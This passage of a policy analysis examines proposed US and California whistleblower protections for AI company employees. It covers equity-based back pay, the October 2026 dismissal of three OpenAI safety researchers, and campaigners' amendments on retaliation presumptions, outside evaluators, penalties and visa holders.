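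Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, think that the bill probably lets workers recover some unvested shares, but that the case law is thin and contested. They cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages. The question matters a great deal at AI companies. They cite self-reported figures showing that the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity.

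Reinstatement could be worth more to this engineer than any of the cash. The bill would restore the seniority they would have had, so the shares might start vesting again. But many workers would not want to return to a team whose managers have just lost a lawsuit. A quick court order keeping the engineer in their job would avoid this problem. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask for one, so its short list of remedies is more useful than it seems for someone with this much unvested equity.

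### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI announced on 1 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the three employees disagreed about most of the circumstances. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", ABC News reported. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not detail the violations, but said its work required "a high degree of trust".

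The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied that their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their jobs, in a passage that Koch and his co-authors quote. Korbak said talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was his job. Balesni had been working with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said an IT error by OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email, and that she had reported her mistake within minutes. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

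A retaliation claim might fail before a court had to decide whom to believe, because California law does not protect disclosures made to METR or on social media. The researchers would need to rely on another disclosure, such as a report to a manager that OpenAI was breaking the law or, if SB 53 covered their jobs, that its models posed a catastrophic danger. Proving that OpenAI knew who had spoken out would be easier than in an anonymous case, because the three had used their own names.

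If the dismissed employees could show that a protected report contributed to their firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. The best evidence would be its written rules, the messages in question and its treatment of other staff. Its explanation would look strong if it had also fired people who shared similar material with a commercial partner, and weak if it had only warned them.

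The dismissals may affect other staff no matter who is right. An engineer who can't tell which message led to Korbak's dismissal may decide not to send any. The researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the matter had chilled a culture of open disagreement.

An earlier dismissal at OpenAI shows how hard it is to prove an employer's motive. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and concerns, and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing suggests retaliation, but companies sometimes discover real misconduct soon after someone complains.

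### Changes that campaigners want

AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, want Congress to pass a stronger version of the federal bill, with amendments set out by Gitau and colleagues. Each amendment would fix a gap, but some would create new problems.

#### Equity

AIWI and CARMA would define back pay to include "equity or equity-like compensation". This is probably their best proposal, because most of what a senior engineer stands to lose may be in shares. A company could fairly object to paying double for shares that the engineer would have earned only by working four more years. The proposed wording covers pay "otherwise owed", which most naturally means the shares due before the engineer returned to work or found another job. The engineer in the example would then receive $800,000 rather than $4.3 million. Congress could remove the doubt by adding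 a sentence.

#### A 90-day presumption

If an employer punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, the court would presume retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. Gitau and colleagues take this idea from California's SB 497. The presumption would help people like the executive OpenAI fired in January, but only if the law protected what they had reported.

An employee who expects to lose their job could send a tip for protection. The presumption might also apply to employers that did not know about the tips. Suppose a company lays off 400 of its 4,000 staff, and 20 employees have sent anonymous tips in the past 90 days. About two of them would lose their jobs by chance. With sealed proof, both could claim the presumption, and the company would have to show that it did not know about their tips.

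For anonymous tips, the larger flaw is that the 90-day presumption starts on the date of the report. A regulator may take four months to contact the company. If the company then identifies the engineer and fires them within a week, the presumption has already expired. The period should start when the employer first learns of the report or begins to suspect someone. That would protect the engineer better, and the presumption would not apply to an employer that never knew about the report.

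#### Outside evaluators

The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. It therefore doesn't cover evaluators who test a model under an unpaid partnership with the developer, though they may be among the first to notice that the developer has misreported a result. AIWI and CARMA would protect anyone whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement.

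Congress has widened whistleblower laws in this way before. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators who complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the shareholder-fraud law, many because the worker was employed by a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also covers the employees of a public company's contractors.

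The proposed wording may be too broad, however. Thousands of customers might test an unreleased model under a written agreement, and some of them compete with its developer. Developers might also hesitate to give evaluators access if ending it later could lead to a retaliation claim. Congress could limit the protection to people the developer has engaged to assess safety, which would cover METR's staff but not a bank trying out a chatbot.

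#### Fines and prison

AIWI and CARMA propose letting the Labor Department fine an individual up to $10,000 for each violation, and an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue. They argue that a payout of $600,000 means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They are right, but 1% of revenue is a very high maximum for large companies. An AI company with revenue of $5 billion could pay $50 million for one dismissal, and Alphabet, with revenue of about $400 billion, could pay $4 billion. The department would rarely impose the maximum, but fear of it might lead managers to keep someone who really had mishandled secrets. Capping the fine at a multiple of the worker's loss would reduce this risk.

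The proposed criminal penalties are harder to defend. A manager who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or for up to five years if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Most of the AI whistleblowers the bill was written to help would be disclosing such a danger, so the "aggravated" offence would be the usual one. Managers facing prosecution could also refuse to testify, which might make it harder for the worker to win compensation. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and hope that the threat will deter managers. Retaliating against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence is already a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

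#### Relief before the case ends

AIWI and CARMA also want courts to be able to stop retaliation while a case continues. The aviation procedure in the bill already provides for early reinstatement, but only after investigators find reasonable cause, and courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce these orders. A clear power to grant injunctions would remove that doubt and could also protect an engineer whom the company has threatened but not yet fired.

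#### Visa holders

Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer. If a company fires an engineer with an H-1B visa, a common work visa for specialists, the engineer generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. The federal bill would make them wait 180 days before suing. Without a new sponsor or immigration status, the engineer would have to leave about four months before then, perhaps with a partner and children, and might also lose progress towards permanent residence.

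The bill's ban on retaliation does not mention immigration. AIWI and CARMA would treat it as retaliation if an employer withdrew visa support because of a protected report. Under their proposal, a worker who made a credible case that retaliation had put their immigration status at risk would get permission to work and protection from removal from the country for up to two years, renewable while their complaint was pending.

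People concerned about immigration fraud would object that visa holders could file weak complaints in order to stay. The proposal guards against this by requiring documents that show both the report and what the employer did afterwards. An engineer who had used an anonymous line might have no such documents, so visa holders especially need sealed proof. They would also have to show that proof to the Department of Homeland Security, which might worry someone who had reported a government project.

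### The federal proposals in December 2026

Six senators, three from each party, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Neither the bill nor its House companion, H.R. 3460, had become law by December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

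The amendment that Senators Grassley and Coons offered to the annual defence bill in June 2026 had better prospects, because Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year. On 8 December, the US House of Representatives published a text of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It also contains a water-projects act, a forestry act and a State Department authorisation, so a clause on AI whistleblowers would not be out of place. It is unclear whether the text keeps the amendment, and AI staff cannot rely on it until that is confirmed and the bill becomes law.

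Several newer proposals would change which AI conduct is illegal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Reports to that regulator could be much more useful than reports to today's agencies. The whistleblower bill would protect reports of federal violations, and such a law would bring a wider range of dangerous conduct under that protection.

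None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. The effect of the Great American AI Act, a separate draft, on state law would depend on its final wording. If Congress barred states from regulating AI development, SB 53 and its whistleblower protections might become unenforceable. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to employers generally, not just AI companies. But it protects reports of lawbreaking, and violating SB 53's safety rules would no longer be illegal if those rules had no force. In December 2025 a coalition of whistleblower groups published a letter that supported the federal whistleblower bill and opposed overriding state law. The two positions are consistent because the bill as introduced protects reports of federal violations and serious dangers, but not reports that a company has broken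 a state's AI law.
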